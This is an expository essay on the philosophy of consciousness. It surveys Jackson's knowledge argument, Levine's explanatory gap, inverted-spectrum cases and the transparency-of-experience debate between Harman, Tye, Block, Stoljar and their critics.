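Jackson also accepted that the brain causes qualia but that qualia have no effects on the physical world. He answered the objection that useless properties would not have evolved by arguing that qualia could be a by-product of useful brain processes, just as the weight of a polar bear's coat, which slows the bear down, is a by-product of its warmth. He also argued that we can know about other people's qualia by inferring from their behaviour to its cause in the brain, and from there to the qualia that the brain also causes. Similarly, someone who reads a football result in one newspaper can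 infer that another newspaper reported it too, though neither copied the other, because the match caused both reports.

People's reports of their own qualia are harder to explain. If qualia affect nothing physical, they don't affect how Mary's mouth moves when she says, "So that is what red is like." Jackson allowed that qualia might affect other mental states, and thought this would help explain how people become aware of them. But if Mary's awareness of the quale then affected what she said, the quale would have affected something physical. Jackson later changed his mind, and in *Postscript on Qualia* he held that his earlier reflections gave no reason to think that Mary learns anything new about how things are.

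### Levine's explanatory gap

Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, drew a weaker conclusion, which he thought better captured what makes philosophers uneasy about materialism. He began with an argument by Saul Kripke. If heat is the motion of molecules, then heat could not exist without that motion. Someone who thinks they are imagining heat without it is really imagining something else that causes sensations of warmth. Now suppose that pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres, which philosophers call C-fibres. It seems that pain could exist without the firing too, but we cannot explain this as the same kind of mistake, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Kripke concluded that pain is not the firing of C-fibres.

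Levine kept the contrast between heat and pain but explained it differently. Before anyone knew what heat was, people thought of it as whatever causes sensations of warmth, makes mercury expand, and so on. Physicists have shown how moving molecules do these things, which leaves nothing more to understand. An account of C-fibres could likewise explain how a cut makes someone pull their hand away. But people also think of pain as having a certain feel, and nothing about C-fibres explains why their firing should feel that way rather than some other way. Levine says that, similarly, the physical story about seeing a ripe apple does not explain why the experience has its particular character rather than that of seeing a cucumber.

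Levine took this, with good reason, to be a gap only in our understanding. If we cannot see why C-fibre firing should hurt, we will easily imagine the firing without the pain, even if that is impossible. The gap therefore explains Kripke's intuition whether or not the intuition is true, and pain could be the firing of C-fibres even if we never understand why. In his later *Mind and Illusion*, Jackson describes Mary's story as a vivid way of claiming that nobody could deduce how things look from a physical account. Levine could accept this claim and still deny that anything non-physical exists.

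Levine accepted that some facts have no explanation, such as the value of the gravitational constant, which physicists do not derive from more basic laws. A critic might say that the link between C-fibres and pain is another of these brute facts, but Levine thought it would be odd for brute facts to first appear in something as complicated as a brain.

The gap also limits third-person knowledge. Suppose we meet aliens who wince and cry out as we do, but whose hydraulic nervous systems have D-valves that open when our C-fibres would fire. Our sort of pain might be the firing of C-fibres, or it might be either C-fibres firing or D-valves opening. If we knew why C-fibre firing hurts, we could check whether the opening of D-valves shares the feature responsible. Without that explanation, Levine thought, no evidence could decide between the two hypotheses, even though one of them might be true.

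So Levine's argument requires an asymmetry between two kinds of explanation, but no further property. It also requires that people have some grasp of how pain feels beyond knowing what pain does.

### The inverted spectrum

To support his claim about apples and cucumbers, Levine imagined each of the two physical accounts going with the experience that in fact belongs to the other. This is a version of an old idea found in Locke, who supposed that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, and thought that nobody could ever find out.

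The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* works through the idea with two perceivers called Nonvert and Invert. Nonvert has ordinary colour vision. Invert's experiences have differed from Nonvert's since birth, with red swapped for green and blue for yellow. Applied to a few familiar objects, the swap gives this:

| Object | What both call its colour | What Invert's experience of it is like |
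|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | Red | Nonvert's experience of a cucumber |
| Cucumber | Green | Nonvert's experience of a strawberry |
| Lemon | Yellow | Nonvert's experience of a cornflower |
| Cornflower | Blue | Nonvert's experience of a lemon |
| Orange | Orange | Nonvert's experience of a turquoise stone |

Invert and Nonvert both learned the word "red" from adults who pointed at strawberries, so they use it for the same things. They sort fruit into the same piles and match a lemon to the same tin of paint. They also agree about which colours resemble each other. Both place orange between red and yellow, because Invert's experience of an orange lies between her experiences of strawberries and lemons, just as turquoise lies between green and blue for Nonvert.

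Human colour vision, however, is slightly asymmetrical. The most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues, so Invert would judge the most vivid things she calls "blue" to be lighter than the most vivid things she calls "yellow", and Nonvert would disagree. People can also distinguish more shades between blue and red than between yellow and green. A careful tester would therefore detect Invert's inversion. Sydney Shoemaker and Ned Block replied that it is enough if some possible creatures have colour experiences that could be swapped undetectably. But David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon have argued that every possible range of such qualities must be asymmetrical.

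Shoemaker (1982) also argued for the possibility of inversion from a case involving one person. Someone might wake up to find that coals look blue and the sky looks red. They might then learn to use colour words like everyone else while remembering the change, and later forget that anything had changed. If all this is possible, it seems that someone could have been that way from birth. A sceptic will object that once the person has forgotten the change, they behave normally and notice nothing wrong, perhaps because their experiences have gone back to normal.

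The inverted spectrum example has to meet different conditions in different arguments. Functionalists hold that the causes and effects of a mental state make it the state it is, so an argument against them needs a possible Invert whose experiences have all the same causes and effects as Nonvert's. An argument against physicalism needs the two to be physically identical as well. Both arguments require the perceivers to differ in some further property. An argument that we cannot know what others' experiences are like needs only an inversion that our evidence doesn't rule out, and Levine's argument needs only one that we can imagine.

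A physicalist can accept the inversion case if Invert and Nonvert have different brains. Shoemaker accepted it and identified what colour experiences are like with properties of the nervous system. A scientist who knew which properties those were could then detect the inversion. Only a physically identical pair would differ in a way that no third-person investigation could reveal, and that version of the case is the hardest to accept as possible.

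### What people are acquainted with

All these arguments rely on what people know about their own experience. Nagel can say his Martians are wrong because human beings know what it is like to be human. Jackson needs Mary to discover a property of experience when she sees a tomato, and Levine needs people to be familiar with the feel of pain. Ross notes in *Spectrum Inversion* that Block asks readers to imagine an inversion happening to themselves, and that this is appealing partly because people seem to be authorities on what their own experiences are like.

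It is hard to deny that people know what their experiences are like. But this shows that experience has a further property only if they know it through acquaintance with features of the experience itself, and not just with features of the things they see. We could say that seeing her first tomato acquaints Mary with a new property of her experience, or that it acquaints her with red, which is a property of the tomato. If the transparency thesis is true, only the second description fits what she will find by introspection, and any difference between Invert and Nonvert must lie in the colours that their experiences represent, as Harman went on to argue.

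The thesis would not remove the epistemic asymmetry, since someone would still have to explain why Mary could not know in her room what red looks like. Block would also have a reply, which Tye reports. We know by introspection what it is like to see blue. If what it is like consists in qualia, which are intrinsic, non-representational properties, then we are aware of qualia, although Block does not think introspection presents them to us *as* such properties. Harman and Tye therefore cannot answer Block just by reporting that they find only the blue when they look inward. They also have to show that knowing what it is like to see blue is knowing about something other than qualia.

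## Harman's argument, 1990

Harman (1990), in *The intrinsic quality of experience*, set out to defend functionalism, the view that its causes and effects make a mental state the state it is. Functionalists think the material matters only because it makes those causal relations possible. The same program can run on computers built from different materials, and on this view a silicon creature could believe, want and see things if its internal states stood in the right relations. Critics complained that functionalists leave out how experience feels, and Harman answered three versions of the complaint:

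- People who attend to a pain, or to their experience of an apple's redness, are aware of an intrinsic quality of the experience, which means a quality it has in itself, apart from its relations to anything else. Functionalists describe only relations, so they leave this quality out.
- A person blind from birth could know all the physical and functional facts about colour vision without knowing what it is like to see something red.
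- Two people's visual systems could function in the same way even though things that look red to one of them look green to the other.

Harman reprinted the essay, with some changes of wording, in *Reasoning, Meaning, and Mind* (1999). He says there that he is mostly elaborating points that Elizabeth Anscombe, David Armstrong and others had made long before. He thinks all three objections fail once we distinguish the properties of an experience's object from the properties of the experience itself.

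### The Fountain of Youth and the painted unicorn

Ponce de León searched Florida for a fountain whose water would give eternal youth to anyone who drank it. There is no such fountain, but he was still looking for a fountain and not for something in his mind, since he already had the idea of one. Harman uses the term "intentional object" for what a search is for, or what a picture or experience is of, whether or not that object exists.

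A painting of a unicorn has an intentional object that does not exist. The unicorn has four legs and a horn, while the painting is flat, covered with paint, and has no legs. Similarly, people who imagine a unicorn are imagining an animal, not a picture of an animal, even if something like a picture in their heads helps them do it.

Harman uses these examples against the argument from illusion. When Eloise hallucinates something brown and green, sense-datum theorists conclude that she sees a brown and green thing in her mind. Harman replies that "see" has two senses. In the first, Macbeth sees a dagger that doesn't exist, and in the second, people can see only what exists. If Eloise sees something brown and green only in the first sense, we have no more reason to look for a brown and green thing in her mind than to look for a fountain in Ponce de León's. If sense-datum theorists mean the second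 sense, their claim needs an argument, and nobody has yet given one.

An opponent might find a mental dagger easier to believe in than a dagger that does not exist. Harman admits that he has no worked-out theory of intentional objects, and he is willing to believe that strictly there are no non-existent ones. But any good theory has to allow that Ponce de León was looking for something, the Fountain of Youth, and Harman expects that theory to cover Macbeth as well. This is reasonable, although searching differs from hallucinating. The fountain never seemed to be in front of Ponce de León, whereas Macbeth's dagger seems to be in front of him, with a definite shape. Sense-datum theorists want an explanation of this. Harman can say that Macbeth's visual state represents a dagger, but the search example does not show that his explanation is better than theirs.

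Klaassen raises a different doubt in *On Gilbert Harman's The Intrinsic Quality of Experience*. Someone could search for the Morning Star without searching for the Evening Star, if they didn't know that the two are the same planet. So even if Ponce de León was not searching for something mental, the Fountain of Youth might still be something mental. Harman can accept this, since he only needs to show that the argument from illusion doesn't prove its conclusion. Klaassen also takes him to infer that the conclusion is false because the argument for it is bad. That inference would be a mistake, but Harman rejects the conclusion for a separate reason, based on introspection.

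### Eloise and the paint

Someone looking at a painting of a unicorn can attend to the pattern of paint that makes it a picture of a unicorn. Harman (1990) thinks that Eloise cannot do anything similar when she sees a tree. He says she is not aware of the intrinsic features of her experience that make it an experience of a tree, which he calls "mental paint". (Block, in *Attention and Mental Paint*, later used the phrase more broadly, for any quality of perception that goes beyond what the perceiver is directly aware of and what the perception represents.) Eloise experiences the colours she sees as features of the tree and its surroundings. Harman invites readers to look at a tree and try to attend to intrinsic features of their own experience, and predicts that they will find only features of the tree.

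These features include the tree's relations to where Eloise is standing. From there, it hides some other trees and takes up about the same visual angle as a smaller tree nearby. Like Reid, Harman takes these to be objective facts about the tree and the viewpoint. If the tree looks smaller as Eloise walks away, she isn't necessarily noticing a change in her mental paint.

With its steps spelled out, the argument is:

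1. When Eloise attends to her seeing of the tree, she experiences every feature she finds as a feature of the tree or its surroundings, including their relations to where she stands.
2. Other people are like Eloise in this respect.
3. A feature of what an experience represents need not be a feature of the experience.
4. So what people find when they attend to their experiences gives them no reason to think that they are aware of its intrinsic features.
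5. People are not introspectively aware of intrinsic features of their experiences.
6. So functionalists who leave out these intrinsic features leave out nothing that people are introspectively aware of.

Harman's evidence for steps 1 and 2 is a description of an imaginary perceiver and a prediction about his readers. The description is plausible for the colours and shapes of trees, but less obviously right for other aspects of perception. Demircioğlu (2020), in *Harman on Mental Paint and the Transparency of Experience*, argues that Harman conflates the claim that people cannot introspect mental paint with the claim that they cannot introspect the activity of seeing. These claims differ because the same activity can have different objects, just as someone can give a soccer ball and a basketball the same kick.

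Someone who looks at a square tile and then feels it with their eyes closed can easily tell seeing from touching, although both experiences are of something square. Demircioğlu takes this to show that people can introspect the activity. He also cites Broad, who wrote that seeing seems to leap across space to the surfaces of distant things, while sounds seem to spread out from distant sources and fill the space around them. But Broad seems to be describing mainly where colours and sounds appear to be, which Harman could count as part of what the experiences represent. The tile case is harder for Harman. He could say that sight also represents the tile's colour and touch its warmth, but in a later reply to Block he accepted that seeing something ahead and to the right is not normally like hearing something there. A functionalist can try to explain such differences by the different roles that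 sight and hearing play, but that explanation goes beyond distinguishing an experience from its object.

### Which features Eloise is not aware of

Harman argues only that introspection does not reveal the intrinsic features of experience, and he allows that it can reveal other features. Eloise can be aware of her experience as an experience of seeing a tree, and Harman counts this as awareness of a feature of the experience, namely its content. But she has no access to the intrinsic features that give it this content.

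Many later readers attribute this broader claim to Harman. Demircioğlu and Klaassen point out that he never uses the word "transparency" in the essay, but Tye quotes the Eloise passage beside Moore's remarks about the diaphanous element when he introduces the transparency thesis. The broader claim can be reconciled with what Harman wrote if Eloise is aware only *that* her experience is of a tree, and knows this by attending to the tree. Tye allows for this kind of awareness, but Harman does not describe it explicitly.

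Harman also allows that people could learn about intrinsic features of their experiences in unusual ways. Suppose David watches his own brain surgery in a mirror and sees the neural firing that makes up part of his current experience. He is then aware of intrinsic features of that experience, but only in the way the surgeon is. This does not help the critic of functionalism, who needs a kind of awareness that only David has.

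A more difficult case is that Eloise might be aware of intrinsic features of her experience without being aware of them *as* intrinsic features, which is how Block thinks people are aware of qualia. Harman accepts that this may happen in some sense. He compares Eloise to Ortcutt, who is aware of a man who is a spy without being aware of him as a spy. In Harman's view, the intrinsic features would matter no more to Eloise's mental life than the man's being a spy matters to Ortcutt's perception of him. But if qualia exist, they are what makes seeing green differ from seeing red for Eloise, so they matter a great deal to her mental life. The comparison therefore works only for someone who already agrees that the intrinsic features make no difference to what her experience is like, which leaves Block's reply available.

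### From "not found" to "not aware of"

Step 5 is a stronger claim than step 4. Eloise might fail to find mental paint because she is not aware of it, or because she is aware of it but can't tell it apart from the features of the tree. Demircioğlu accuses Harman of ignoring the second possibility. If an artist paints a white unicorn in white paint, the unicorn and the paint are the same colour, and a viewer who attends to the white may be attending to both. Nothing in the definition of mental paint rules out being aware of it without being able to distinguish it from what it represents.

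This is a good objection to step 5. Demircioğlu goes further and argues that mental paint is identical to properties of the object. On this view, the redness of a coffee cup is one of the properties that make an experience of the cup an experience of something red, because if the experience had represented the cup as green, it would not have been an experience of a red cup. So introspection does reveal mental paint, and the critics of functionalism were not confusing two different things.

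The argument for this identity is weak. If the word "red" had meant green, it would not have been a word for red things, but this does not make redness a property of the ink used to write it. Harman wants to know what makes a state represent red, and "redness" does not answer that question any better for experiences than for words. Demircioğlu allows that other properties, such as being caused by the object, may contribute.

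Harman wavers between the two steps. He says that Eloise has "no access at all" to the intrinsic features, which is step 5, but later concludes that simple inspection of experience does not establish the objection to functionalism, which is closer to step 4. The weaker claim is enough for his defence, because the critic said that introspection reveals something functionalists leave out, and Harman can reply that it does not clearly do so. He adds that he has no positive argument that Eloise's experience must be like that of a functional duplicate made of different material. People who use the Eloise passage to show that there are no qualia, or that what an experience represents fixes its phenomenal character, do need step 5, and the passage offers little support for it beyond a confident report.

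### The answer to sense-datum theorists

A sense-datum theorist can say that Eloise is aware of mental paint whenever she sees colours, because the colours are in her mind. Harman replies that the colours seem to her to belong to the tree. He thinks the sense-datum theory came from the argument from illusion, which he has already rejected, and not from careful study of experience.

How things seem to Eloise cannot by itself refute the sense-datum theory. Sense-datum theorists agree that she finds only the objects of her awareness, and she could be wrong about where the colours are. Klaassen, following a distinction in *The Argument from Diaphanousness*, concludes that the appeal to introspection counts only against people who think phenomenal character depends on something besides the objects of experience. This underrates Harman's answer a little. If the colours seem to be on the tree, anyone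 who locates them elsewhere needs a reason, and Harman thinks the usual reason is a bad one.

Klaassen's best example is a feeling in our lips. When we attend to it, we find only the feeling, but it is hard to conceive of it existing when nobody feels it. So at least some objects of experience seem to depend on the mind. Harman's view of pain suggests a reply. A slipped disc can press on a nerve and make it seem that something is wrong in someone's leg when nothing is. According to Harman, when we say this person's pain exists, we mean that the experience exists, and when we say it is in the leg, we mean that the experience represents a disturbance there. An unfelt pain would then be inconceivable because an experience that nobody has is inconceivable. This reply requires "pain" to switch between two meanings within a single sentence, which not everyone will accept.

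Harman's criticism of the argument from illusion also does not apply to sense-datum theories that make no claim about the objects of perception. In *A Theory of Sense-Data* (2024), sense-data are neural states that serve as vehicles of perception. The perceiver encounters them first-personally, and their qualities differ in kind from those of external things. On this theory Eloise perceives the tree, not a sense-datum, so the theorist can agree that the green she sees belongs to the tree. The theory still conflicts with Harman's claim that she has no first-personal access to the vehicle, but that claim depends on step 5.

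### The person blind from birth

Harman agrees that a person blind from birth does not know what it is like to see something red, but he denies that such a person could know all the functional facts. On his view, concepts make up the contents of mental states, and each concept is defined by how it functions. To have the full concept of red, someone must be disposed to apply it immediately on seeing something red. People blind from birth never had this concept, but people who lose their sight as adults normally keep it, because they could still use it this way if their sight returned.

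The blind person therefore cannot fully understand the functional fact that a certain concept becomes active when a normal perceiver sees something red in good light. They may know that some concept becomes active when light of a certain frequency reaches the eye, but Harman says this is different knowledge. He prefers this reply to that of the philosopher David Lewis, who held that the blind person lacks only certain skills, such as recognising red things by sight. Harman thinks they clearly lack information as well.

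The reply protects functionalism, but if it is right, no textbook could teach a blind reader all the functional facts about vision. Even a complete third-person description would leave that reader ignorant of something. Harman seems to accept this. In his introduction to the 1999 collection, he says that a purely objective account of the mind cannot describe what it is like to see things in colour. So Nagel was right that some knowledge depends on a point of view, but this does not show that the knowledge is about anything non-functional.

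Jackson's Mary is harder to fit into this account than someone blind from birth, because her eyes and brain work normally. Before her release, she may already be disposed to respond to the first red thing she sees with the right kind of representation. If that disposition is enough for the full concept of red, lacking the concept cannot explain why she doesn't know what it is like to see red. If it isn't enough, Harman has to say what else the concept requires. The natural answer is that Mary needs to have seen something red, but that leaves open what the experience gives her that the disposition did not.

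### Alice, Fred and Harry

In Harman's version of the inverted spectrum, strawberries look to Fred the way grass looks to Alice, although both call strawberries "red" and their visual systems function alike. Harman argues that this has surprising consequences. People normally use their perceptual representation of a thing as their belief about it, so Alice and Fred must have different beliefs about a strawberry's colour. Both express these beliefs by saying "It is red", so they must mean different things by "red". But they belong to the same linguistic community and use the word in the same way, so we would normally say that they mean the same thing by it, even if one of them turned out to be a robot. Harman concludes that functionalists need not be embarrassed to deny that the case is possible.

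This is a good argument against people who think that Alice and Fred see strawberries as having different colours, but not against those who think that Alice and Fred represent the same colour with different mental paint. Shoemaker describes a case of the second kind, in which a person's colour experiences change partway through life. Harman calls this person Harry and supposes that he has adapted so completely that even his beliefs about colour are normal again. Shoemaker accepts that in one sense strawberries now look to Harry as they did before the change, but thinks that in another sense they may still look the way grass used to.

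Harman replies that two perceptual experiences with the same content must be psychologically the same, because the content includes everything the person is aware of. This claim is close to representationalism. His only argument for it here is what he has said about Eloise, and anyone who believes in mental paint will reject the claim. He says, fairly, that Shoemaker's case adds nothing to the objection from introspection, because it will persuade only people who already think they are aware of intrinsic features of experience. But his reply doesn't go beyond his answer to that objection either. He also has to say that strawberries gradually came to look to Harry as they once had, and he gives no evidence that they would.

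Shoemaker did not think the case counted against functionalism as he understood it. In *Introspection and Phenomenal Character*, he agrees with Harman and Tye that an experience has its phenomenal character because it has a certain kind of representational content, but unlike other representationalists, he does not reject qualia and spectrum inversion. Someone can therefore accept a representational theory of phenomenal character without accepting Harman's answer about Harry.

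Block's *Inverted Earth* (1990) offered a case that he thought was stronger than the inverted spectrum. On Inverted Earth the sky is yellow, and people call yellow things "blue". A traveller from Earth who arrives wearing lenses that reverse colours notices nothing odd, because the sky looks blue and everyone calls it "blue". Block argued that after enough years there, the traveller's experiences of the sky would come to represent yellow, although what it is like to look at the sky had never changed. Harman's reply about Harry does not apply to this traveller, because it concerns experiences with the same content, and the content of the traveller's experiences is supposed to have changed. To keep the link between content and phenomenal character, Harman would have to say that the content stayed the same, or that the look of the sky changed too slowly for the traveller to notice.

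## Tye's arguments, 1992–2014

Tye wanted to show more than Harman did, namely that there are no qualia and that representation explains what experiences are like. He needed the claim that people are not aware of any features of their experiences, and he offered several arguments for it over about twenty years.

### The Pacific, the square and the apple

In 1992 Tye described standing on a beach in Santa Barbara, transfixed by the intense blue of the Pacific. He decided that he was enjoying a shade of blue, which he experienced as a property of the ocean, rather than a feature of his visual experience. Crane (2000), in *Introspection, intentionality and the transparency of experience*, quotes more of the passage, which ends with Tye concluding that he really delighted in part of the content of his experience. This doesn't follow, because the blue belongs to the water, if it belongs to anything,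 while the content is how the experience represents the water. Tye later withdrew the claims he had made after describing the scene.

In a 1995 passage, Tye asks the reader to look at a square painted blue and try to find a feature of the experience that distinguishes it from other experiences, other than what it is an experience of. He thought this seemed impossible, because one's awareness always slips through the experience to the blueness and squareness of the thing outside. *Seeing through Transparency* (Bordini 2022) treats the passage as one of the two standard statements of the transparency thesis.

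In *The puzzle of transparency*, Tye (2015) gives a version of the argument using an apple and a banana. Someone looking at both can easily switch their attention from one to the other. Tye then asks them to switch it from the apple to their experience of the apple. When he tries, nothing changes, except that he sometimes notices something new about the apple. He is asking for a shift of attention, which doesn't require moving the eyes. For instance, someone staring at a plus sign can attend to the rectangles around it one by one and find out which have longer sides.

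### Four claims

By 2014 Tye had turned these examples into four claims about a person who introspects a visual experience during normal perception:

1. The person is not aware of features of the experience.
2. The person is not aware of the experience itself.
3. The person cannot attend to features of the experience.
4. The only features the person is aware of and can attend to are external ones, such as the colours and shapes of surfaces.

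Tye drops Harman's restriction of transparency to intrinsic features. In some earlier work he wrote as if people lack only *direct* awareness of their experiences, but he now thinks they are not aware of them at all.

The first three claims stay the same for illusion and hallucination, but the fourth has to change. When a straight oar looks bent, the bend is not a feature of the oar or of anything else in the water. For illusions, Tye therefore says people are aware only of features they *experience as* belonging to external things. Someone who hallucinates an oar may have no external thing in front of them that even seems to have the wrong shape. For hallucinations, Tye says people are aware only of features that nothing around them has, but that would belong to external things if they belonged to anything. He admits it is contentious to claim that people can be aware of a property that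 nothing there has.

### Being aware of things and being aware of facts

Many people at first think the second claim is obviously false. Stoljar, in *The Argument from Diaphanousness*, calls it a datum that people can be aware of their experiences in introspection. He thinks that if transparency conflicted with this datum, it would be a paradox and not a reason to prefer one theory of the mind to another.

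Tye's answer uses a distinction that he takes from Dretske. Suppose a cook is facing away from the oven when the timer dings. The cook is now aware that the muffins are ready. But the cook isn't aware of the muffins, the oven or the property of being ready, only of the timer and its ding. Being aware *that* something is so is fact-awareness. Being aware *of* a thing or a property is object-awareness, and the muffins show that people can have fact-awareness without being aware of the things the fact is about. (Dretske called cases like this displaced perception, and thought people learn about their own minds in a similar way.)

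Tye thinks the real datum is only that people can be aware *that* they are having a sensation of blue. Ordinary talk of being aware *of* a mental state doesn't settle the matter against him, because someone who says "I am aware of my penchant for driving fast" may just mean that they are aware that they like driving fast. Tye gives the same answer to people who say they can introspect what their experience represents. A person who thinks that seven is their lucky number can be aware that they think so, and a person looking at a red square can be aware that they have an experience of a red square. Neither person has to inspect a mental item and find a meaning attached to it.

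Tye also thinks that Stoljar's datum assumes too much about what experiences are. According to some versions of adverbialism, a person who sees blue has the property of experiencing blue but does not stand in a relation to a mental item, much as a person can limp without possessing a further thing called a limp. If this is right, the person still experiences blue, but there may be no experience to be aware of.

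Stoljar also considers someone with a very good visual imagination who imagines exactly the scene they are looking at. The seeing and the imagining would represent the same things, but the person could still tell by introspection which was which. Stoljar concludes that the person must be aware of the experience and not just of its objects. Tye can say that the person is aware *that* they are seeing and not imagining. But the cook learns about the muffins by hearing the timer, and Tye needs to explain what corresponds to the timer when the two scenes are exactly alike. Stoljar's own explanation of the difference suggests an answer. Imagining is an act of will, and seeing inclines people to believe what they see. A person might notice these effects without noticing any intrinsic feature of the experience. This is a reasonable start, although noticing an inclination to believe something is itself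 introspection that needs explaining.

### A test for awareness

Tye needs a way to tell when someone is aware of a thing, since he and his opponents disagree about whether people are aware of their experiences. He proposes that being aware of a thing puts you in a position to ask, "What's that?" about it. If you see something move through distorting glass, you can ask this even if you have no idea what the thing is. But if your eyes are pointed straight at a perfectly camouflaged moth on a tree trunk, you can't ask what it is, because you can't pick it out. Tye thinks that you therefore aren't aware of the moth.

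If a colleague puts their head around your office door, you see the colleague, although only the head is visible. So Tye allows the test's question to be about a part of the thing, if that part is large or noticeable enough. He also has to deny that very simple creatures, which can't form thoughts about anything, see things in the relevant sense, though he accepts that they detect them.

A critic might disagree with Tye about the moth. Someone looking at the trunk could point to a grey patch that happens to be the moth's wing and ask, "What's that?", and the correct answer would be "a moth's wing". If this counts as asking about the wing, the person was aware of it without being able to tell it apart from the bark, which is how Block thinks people are aware of qualia. Tye could reply that the person takes themselves to be asking about the bark, and so has not picked out the wing. But then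 passing the test requires telling a thing apart from its surroundings, and people who believe in qualia don't have to accept that awareness requires this.

### The argument from awareness

Tye's simplest argument is:

1. If qualia realism is true, experiences have intrinsic, non-representational features of which people can be directly aware by introspection.
2. In normal perception, people cannot be aware of features of their experiences by introspection.
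3. So qualia realism is false.

The argument depends on its second premise, which is the transparency thesis, and a qualia realist will reject it. Block objects that looking at a blue wall is easy, but that whether one is then aware of intrinsic properties of one's experience is a highly theoretical question, which introspection alone may not be able to answer. Tye replies that the question seems "pretty easy" to him, and that his version of the thesis doesn't use the notion of an intrinsic property. Crane points out that this disagreement is strange, because Tye and Block presumably have much the same kinds of experience, yet they disagree about what is obvious from having them. If the only support for the premise is that it is obvious, Block's denial counts about as much as Tye's assertion.

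The first premise also depends on what "aware" means. Stoljar counts nine ways to interpret direct awareness, which differ in whether the awareness is of a thing, a property or a fact, and in what it must be independent of. He thinks qualia realists need only say that people are aware of the fact that their experience has a certain character, without inferring it or getting it from awareness of another fact. Someone looking at a filing cabinet can know directly that it is in the office, and might similarly know directly what their experience is like while attending only to the cabinet. If this is what qualia realism says, Tye's second premise does not contradict it, because Tye denies only that people are aware of experiences and their features as objects.

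This is a good reply to the argument as Tye states it, but it weakens qualia realism. The cabinet is part of the fact that the cabinet is in the office. The experience is part of the fact that the experience has a certain character, but on this version of the view nobody has to be aware of the experience or its character to know that fact. Stoljar accepts that the two cases differ in this way but denies that the difference affects whether the knowledge is direct. He may be right about directness, but most people who believe in qualia think they find them in their experience, and a qualia realist who accepts Stoljar's reply gives up that claim.

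### The argument from attention

An argument about attention might work better, because people agree more about what they can attend to. In the obvious version, the premise is that people cannot attend to the qualities of their experiences, and the conclusion is that there are no qualia. Stoljar distinguishes two readings of the premise. *Perceptual* attention is focusing on something in the visual or another sensory field. *Cognitive* attention is thinking about something, as when a speaker says, "Let us now attend to the second flaw in the argument." If the premise is about cognitive attention, it is false, because people can certainly think about their experiences. If it is about perceptual attention, a qualia realist can accept it and say that people are aware of qualia in some other way.

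Tye thinks cognitive attention has to be focused thinking, since a person who drifts from topic to topic in a daydream isn't attending to any of them. But he also thinks that the distinction misses the point, which is about what awareness makes possible. His preferred version is:

1. If someone who introspects is aware of their visual experience or any of its qualities, then in normal cases they can attend to at least one of these directly on the basis of that awareness.
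2. Nobody can do this.
3. So in normal cases, people who introspect are not aware of their visual experiences or the qualities of those experiences.
4. So qualia realism is false.

Here the first premise carries the argument. Block himself accepts that when people concentrate on their experience of a tomato, they end up attending to the redness of the tomato, so he has little quarrel with the second premise in ordinary cases. (Some critics do reject it, among them Kind (2003), in *What's So Transparent About Transparency?*, who accepts only weak transparency.)

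Block objects that people are often aware of things they are not attending to. Two people deep in conversation may raise their voices over a jackhammer without noticing it. When somebody mentions the noise, they realise they were aware of it all along. People also sometimes notice the hum of a refrigerator only when it stops. Block thinks people may have the same kind of background awareness of their experiences.

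Tye agrees that attention and awareness are different, but his premise is only that people *can* attend to what they are aware of. The two people can turn their attention to the jackhammer as soon as someone mentions it, so that case fits his premise. Nobody seems able to do this with the experience of a tomato, even when asked. The refrigerator is slightly harder for him, because people notice the hum only once it has stopped, but presumably they could have attended to it a moment earlier if asked. To refute the premise, Block needs something that people are aware of but can't attend to however hard they try.

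Tye's textbook essay includes a case that might be of this kind. If you stare at a plus sign with a row of bars to its right, you can't attend to the fifth bar, and you can't count the bars without moving your eyes. Tye says you are conscious of the bars but not of the fifth bar, just as you can weigh a bag of marbles without weighing any single marble. A critic could say you are conscious of the fifth bar too, but not clearly enough to single it out. It isn't clear how to decide between these descriptions, and Tye needs his to be the right one. He can still say that you can attend to the row, whereas with experience there seems to be nothing to attend to except the tomato, not even a group of things.

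A qualia realist might reply that people attend to their experiences all the time by attending to colours. Tye's third argument begins from this suggestion.

### The argument from a single act of attention

The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin described a person who looks carefully at the sky and wonders whether it is slightly reddish, slightly greenish or pure blue. In her view, this person attends to the phenomenal character of their own colour experience, and does so *by* attending to the colour the sky appears to have. They don't perform two acts of attention. She took this to count against Harman and Tye, since it makes attending to an experience rather easy. Tye thought that much of the description was right and that, with small changes, it could serve as the start of an argument against qualia:

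1. Someone who carefully attends to the colour the sky appears to have thereby attends to an aspect of the phenomenal character of their experience.
2. They do this in a single act of attention, and cannot turn away from the colour towards the phenomenal character.
3. If there are qualia, this single act has two objects: the colour outside and a colour quale in the experience.
4. If a single act of attention takes in properties of two things that share no parts, the person can narrow their attention to either property and ignore the other.
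5. Nobody can attend to the phenomenal character of a colour experience while ignoring the colour.
6. So there is no colour quale.
7. So the person attends to just one thing, the colour they experience.
8. So the colour they experience is the phenomenal character of their experience.
9. The colour they experience is the colour their experience represents.
10. So the colour their experience represents is the phenomenal character of their experience.

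The case against qualia depends on the fourth premise. The premise holds for an apple and a banana, since someone attending to the colours of both can narrow their attention to the colour of either. But suppose two singers hold the same note in perfect unison. A listener can attend to the sound, and may be hearing both voices, but can't narrow their attention to the loudness of one voice. Tye might reply that the listener is aware only of the combined sound. This is plausible if the voices blend completely, but a qualia realist could say something similar about a colour and its quale, which people never experience apart. The premise therefore needs more support than the examples give it.

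Projectivists reject the third premise. They think colours are features of experiences and that people mistakenly attribute them to things around them, so the person has only one property to attend to. Tye replies that his experience of blue is not blue, and that colours by their nature belong to surfaces, films and volumes if they belong to anything.

The second half of the argument depends on the first premise. To show that a colour *is* a phenomenal character, Tye has to assume that people attend to phenomenal character. But his own distinction between two kinds of awareness gives representationalists a reason to doubt this. Perhaps people attend only to the blue of the sky, and are aware *that* their experience has a certain phenomenal character. Representationalists could then deny that there are qualia without saying that what it is like to see the sky is a colour.

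### Properties that nothing has

The transparency thesis would be much less interesting if it covered only accurate perception. To extend it to hallucination, Tye has to say that people are aware of properties that nothing around them has. Charles Siewert objected in 2004 that nobody can attend to what isn't there. He added that if defending transparency requires talk of attending to qualities that nothing has, the thesis no longer seems to be something people can find just by introspection. Other philosophers could just as easily describe someone hallucinating a circle as attending to a circle that does not exist.

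Tye agrees that nobody can attend to what isn't there, but says that an uninstantiated property, one that nothing present has, is there in a hallucination. On his view, someone who hallucinates a red thing gets a good look at redness. This doesn't commit Tye to the view, associated with the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong, that there are things that do not exist, because he believes in the property of being red without believing in a non-existent red thing that has it.

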